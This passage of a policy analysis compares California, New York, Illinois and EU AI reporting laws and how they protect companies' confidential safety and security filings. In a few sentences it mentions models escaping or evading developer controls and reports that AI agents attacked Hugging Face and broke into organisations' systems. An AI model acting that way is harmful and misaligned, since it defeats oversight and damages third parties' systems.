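If BIS promised better protection to a random eight of 15 companies, the results couldn't settle whether protection leads companies to file fully. Suppose all eight filed fully, but only four of the other seven did. If protection made no difference and three companies were always going to file incompletely, all three would still end up in the unprotected group by chance about 8% of the time. The companies would probably also compare terms with each other.

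A better experiment would vary the protection within each company. BIS could randomly assign some of a company's security questions to an audited system and the rest to its ordinary one, then compare how complete the answers were. Differences between companies would then not affect the comparison. BIS would need a way to judge completeness, perhaps by inspecting a few sites in person.

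## What current AI reporting laws promise the companies that file

An AI company's lawyers will judge a compute registry's promises by the statute behind them. They can already study four laws, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report to officials. None of the four creates a compute registry, and only the EU's collects any data on computing power.

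### Which laws collect compute data

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in BIS's proposal. A company has to work out whether its model exceeds that threshold, but it doesn't have to report how many operations it used.

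New York and Illinois copied the threshold and much of the wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on the same date as New York's. All three laws put their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. None of them requires developers to report where their clusters are or how many chips they contain.

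New York could arguably start asking large developers about their computing capacity without passing another law. Every large developer there has to file a statement of its names, addresses, owners and contacts, along with whatever else the state's new AI office requires. The office may also consider extra reporting rules if it decides they would help safety and transparency. A company that dislikes compute registries therefore has reason to follow the office's rulemaking.

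The European Union's *AI Act* covers compute, but only for models. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, must document the computing resources they used for training, and the European Commission can demand that document. Officials could learn from it roughly how large a training run was, but not which building it took place in or what else the company could run there.

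These laws are still a useful guide to what governments will promise, because they cover some of the same secrets as BIS's survey, including how a company guards its model weights and what its unreleased models can do.

### What companies have to file

The most sensitive filing in the three states is a summary of the dangers of models that a company is using internally, perhaps before outsiders know they exist. A large developer sends one every three months unless it arranges another schedule. The summary covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. A summary could reveal to rivals that a powerful new model was coming and to thieves that it was worth stealing.

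Companies also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Theft of model weights counts as an incident under the first part of the definition only if it results in death or injury. If a spy stole a company's weights and kept the theft secret, the company might therefore not have to report it.

The states get little information about how companies prevent such thefts. A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website, including its practices for securing unreleased weights, but it may redact anything whose disclosure would endanger its cybersecurity. It does not separately have to give the state a full security plan, so the states do not collect the most dangerous information covered by BIS's questionnaire.

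The table compares the protections in the four laws. "Not specified" means that the act, or Article 78 for the EU, has no such rule, though general laws on public records or data breaches may still apply.

| Question | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do companies file? | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | The same, plus a statement of owners and contacts | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Notice of the most advanced models, and information on request |
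| Is it exempt from public records requests? | Yes | Yes, but with a drafting error | Yes | No blanket exemption, though officials must protect trade secrets |
| May the company redact? | Yes, in published documents | Yes, in published documents | Yes, including the copy of the audit report the state receives | No general right, and an incomplete answer can bring a fine |
| What security must the agency maintain? | "All necessary precautions" for internal-use summaries | "All reasonable precautions" for internal-use summaries | "All necessary precautions" for internal-use summaries | "Adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" |
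| When must the agency delete the data? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | As soon as it no longer needs the data |
| Whom must the agency tell about a breach? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| What happens to the agency or official after a leak? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Most American breach-notification laws protect people's personal data, so they may not help a company that has lost a trade secret. In Europe, a company could seek damages from the Commission under the EU treaties, but it would have to prove the Commission's fault and its own loss.

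### How far the secrecy goes

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted BIS to provide the same explicit exemption. The exemptions don't mention the ownership statements that New York and Illinois require, but those statements contain little that a rival could use.

Some of the exemptions are carelessly drafted. New York requires internal-use summaries under section 1422 of its law, but exempts those filed "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". The mistake probably comes from borrowing California's text, which puts the duty in its equivalent of section 1421. A judge would likely see what New York's legislators meant. But a separate clause exempts any report that the office passes to another government body, so for now the copy of a summary that the office passes on is more clearly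 exempt than the one the company filed. Illinois made a similar mistake when it exempted employees' reports under section 30, because its whistleblower rules are in section 20.

The California Legislature had to justify its exemption because the state constitution requires findings whenever a law limits access to official records. It found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It didn't mention trade secrets in those findings, though other parts of the law protect them.

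Exempting reports from public records requests doesn't stop officials from sharing them with each other. California and Illinois let officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the officials must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets or cybersecurity. In New York the office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and may consider those risks "at its discretion", so it could lawfully ignore them. A state exemption also doesn't bind a federal agency that receives a copy, so the company would have to rely on federal law to keep that copy secret.

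The laws in all three states protect a company's filings fairly well from publication but only weakly from use for other purposes. California could, for example, choose to send an incident report to a federal official who wanted to tighten export controls.

### What the agencies must do about security

The three states added a security commitment, which BIS's proposal lacked. California's Office of Emergency Services must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know and to protect them from unauthorised access. Illinois imposes the same duty on its emergency management agency and its attorney general. New York requires only "all reasonable precautions" and limits access to staff "authorized to know", so the office can widen access by authorising more people.

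In all three states this duty covers only reports about internal use. The states promise to keep incident reports secret but don't commit to securing them, even though a report might describe how a model evaded its developer's controls. The same is true of any unredacted audit report that Illinois officials receive.

The acts also don't define the precautions. None of them requires encryption, isolated storage or outside inspection of the agency's systems. A court could rule after a theft that the agency had not taken the necessary precautions, but a company has to decide what to write in its next summary before then.

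Article 78(2) of the AI Act goes further by allowing officials to request only data that is "strictly necessary" and requiring them to delete it once they no longer need it. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), each request to a developer of a general-purpose model must state its legal basis and purpose and identify the information required, so when a request arrives, the company can check whether the data is strictly necessary for the stated purpose.

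The deletion rule is harder to check, because the Commission decides when it no longer needs the data. An investigation can last years, and officials can usually justify keeping a file for comparison. The rule is still stronger than those for the EU's data centre database, which set no deadline for erasure.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, a US federal law about hacking rather than AI or computing capacity, offers a more specific security commitment. It provides for companies in critical sectors, including information technology, to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA must protect the reports at least as well as federal standards require for "moderate impact" systems, where a breach could do serious harm. An auditor can check a computer system against a published standard, which isn't possible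 with a phrase like "all necessary precautions".

The 2022 law also exempts the reports from freedom of information requests and, with some exceptions, bars governments from using them to regulate the company that filed. The trade associations didn't ask BIS for that limit on reuse. The duty to report depends on a final rule from CISA, which proposed one in April 2024 and later delayed its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

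Even a named standard might not reassure a company that remembers the intrusion into CISA's system for chemical plants. A standard helps most if an outsider tests whether the agency meets it.

### Whether a company could rely on these promises

A company can check most of the secrecy promises by reading the law, and it would probably notice if an agency broke one, because the document would become public. It can't check the security commitments in the same way, because a thief who copies a file has no reason to announce it, and the state acts don't require an agency that discovers a theft to tell the company.

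Agencies would also face few penalties for breaking the promises. Under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, an official who wilfully discloses a filing can at least be imprisoned. The three state acts set fines only for companies. The New York and Illinois acts also specify that they create no private right of action for violations. Legislators probably wrote this to protect developers from lawsuits by the public, but a developer would also struggle to use either act to sue an agency for careless storage.

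New York and Illinois have, perhaps by accident, dealt with another part of the commitment problem. Both charge large developers a proportionate share of the cost of running the scheme. In the earlier invented example, the agency had little reason to spend $10 million on storage that mostly benefited the companies. If it can charge them for the storage, each of the 15 companies pays about $670,000 and saves about $23.5 million. The companies should be glad to pay, although neither act requires the agency to spend the money on security.

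Three state schemes also create more copies, because a developer active in all three states would send a similar internal-use summary to each. If each copy had a 2% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak within five years would be about 26%, compared with 9.6% for a single copy. Each state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting law in place of its own, but California and New York allow this only for incident reports, and New York still requires a copy of the federal report.

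The larger chance of a leak may not matter much if the summaries contain little information. Suppose a leaked summary would cost a company $20 million, which is also an invented figure. With three copies, the expected loss would be about $5.2 million, less than the $10 million of goodwill in the example, so the company would file even without a fine. The loss is low because each state asks for a summary that the company writes itself, and the company can reduce its risk further by making the summary vaguer.

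The state penalties wouldn't do much to prevent that. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York and Illinois can fine up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The EU's maximum fine for ignoring or misleading the Commission is much higher, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The larger of the two applies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, well above the $127 million penalty needed for full reporting in the earlier example.

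The four AI laws offer some of what CCIA and SIIA requested from BIS in 2024, including exemptions from public records laws, confidential channels for internal-use summaries, need-to-know access in California and Illinois, and data minimisation in the EU. But even combined, their protections would not have met SIIA's most detailed requests. None of the laws requires isolated storage, as SIIA wanted, or describes the agency's security protocols, as CCIA wanted.

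### Illinois keeps the secrets at the company

Illinois handles the risk of theft better. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer follows the act's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company can require the auditor to read the material on company premises, and can restrict taking notes, copying documents or removing anything.

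The company then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report, and sends the redacted copy to the state. It keeps the unredacted version while the model is in use and for five years afterward. If officials ask to see the report, the company can still apply the permitted redactions.

A hacker who breached the Illinois agency would find mostly what companies had already posted on their websites. Each developer keeps the sensitive versions, which it already has to protect. The fund groups similarly kept their own portfolios while the SEC improved its filing system.

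A compute registry could handle its security questions the same way, with an auditor visiting the site and the agency receiving only a result.

The auditor is the weak point because the developer chooses and pays it. The act bans financial interests between them and forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The redactions also limit what the state can do about a lenient audit, since officials may not see the passages they would need to judge it.

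### How companies influenced the terms

Companies lobbied on all of this, but the record seldom shows what they feared. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature lists late amendments. One removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules and replaced them with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. Another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

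The analysis doesn't attribute the amendments to anybody. The first would suit a company worried about publication. In the model's terms, it replaces a guaranteed disclosure with a possible leak, which should make companies willing to report more. The second weakens the deterrent to reporting less. A company that mainly disliked regulation would have welcomed both, so we can infer little about motive from the two together.

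New York's law changed even more. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to give the state attorney general their unredacted safety protocols on request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It would also have required them to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text contains neither requirement.

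Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. One change removed the attorney general's access to unredacted protocols, which reduces what a hacker could steal from the state. But the amended law also dropped a duty to have safeguards against unreasonable risks, which has nothing to do with leaks. The companies seem to have wanted fewer requirements in general, with somewhat better security as a side effect.

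In Europe, the argument was partly about a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Google signed it in the summer of 2025 but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and releasing AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures it said went beyond the act. The European Commission (2026) says most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed.

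Google's complaint is the closest to the fear of data breaches behind this dispute, though "exposing" could mean exposure to rivals, the public or officials as easily as to thieves. Google signed despite its complaint. Meta had a better opportunity to say that it didn't trust the Commission to protect its secrets, but its main public objections were about the law.

### The Commission asks about security

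In August 2026 the Commission asked developers some of the questions that BIS had planned to ask. Its power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models had begun on August 2. By August 26 it had sent its first binding requests for information, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). (Mondaq dates them to August 29, which is too late for a story published three days earlier.)

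Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the EU wanted to be sure developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. The main question was how developers prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside security recommendations and how they monitored the use of a model after its release.

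Full answers about physical and cyber protections would create the same risk as BIS's survey, because they would put descriptions of many developers' defences in one place. The companies have to rely on the Commission's assurance that it will protect the answers adequately and eventually delete them.

Virkkunen later said that the security questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. Euractiv and Mondaq both report more than 30 recipients for the copyright requests alone. Virkkunen's figure of about 20 fits better with Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), in which the Commission puts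 the total for both subjects at more than 30.

The timing made it hard for companies to object. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. A developer that refused to discuss its security a month later, on the grounds that the Commission might be hacked, would have received little sympathy.

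It is not yet public whether the ten companies answered the security questions fully, partially or late. Euractiv reports that a company that ignores a request gets a second one before it risks a fine, so even a refusal could take months to lead to a penalty. If the answers are vague, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. That would show what the model can do, but probably not whether the server hall is physically secure.

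### Missing summaries of training data

There is some evidence of partial filing under the AI Act, but on a different subject, training data. Developers must publish a summary of the data they used to train a general-purpose model, and Euractiv found that many had given little or no information. The Commission sent its copyright requests to developers that hadn't published the summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

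These gaps appeared in a year when the duty applied but the Commission couldn't yet enforce it. A company that published nothing risked losing some goodwill but didn't risk a fine, much like the European data centre operators who didn't file. Some of the missing summaries may not have been due yet, though, because the act gives companies two more years to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

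Fear of a breach can't explain the gaps, because the summaries are public. The obvious risk for a developer is that an author or publisher will find their work in the summary and sue. Rivals could also use it to learn what a successful model was trained on, and better storage at the Commission would change neither risk.

### What secrecy hides from the public

The training summaries had to be public, so journalists could report that they were missing. But if one of the ten companies gives the Commission few details about its security, outsiders have no public page to check. The Commission didn't at first name the companies it had asked.

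The same is true in the American states. A reader can see that a company has redacted part of its framework, and the company must describe the redaction and justify it as far as secrecy allows. Nobody outside the agency can see how thorough an internal-use summary is. The public gets an annual report of anonymised, aggregated incident information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few large developers, a careful agency may have to leave out almost everything interesting to keep the companies anonymous.

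Secrecy therefore makes it safer for a company to report fully, but easier to get away with reporting less. In the model, secrecy lowers both q and d. An agency with enough technical staff could compensate by checking the filings itself, but a small office that has never seen another company's summary may not recognise a poor one.

Employees are the best remaining check in California and Illinois, where the acts protect staff who work on safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. These employees may have read the original risk assessment and can tell officials if the summary left out the most serious risks. New York's act has no such protection, so staff there would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower laws.

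New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have filed their ownership statements. A company that isn't on the list will have to explain why, or pay $1,000 a day if the state decides it should be there. The lists don't cover internal-use summaries. Adding the date each company last sent one would reveal late filing without giving a competitor or a thief anything useful, though it wouldn't show whether the summary was thorough.
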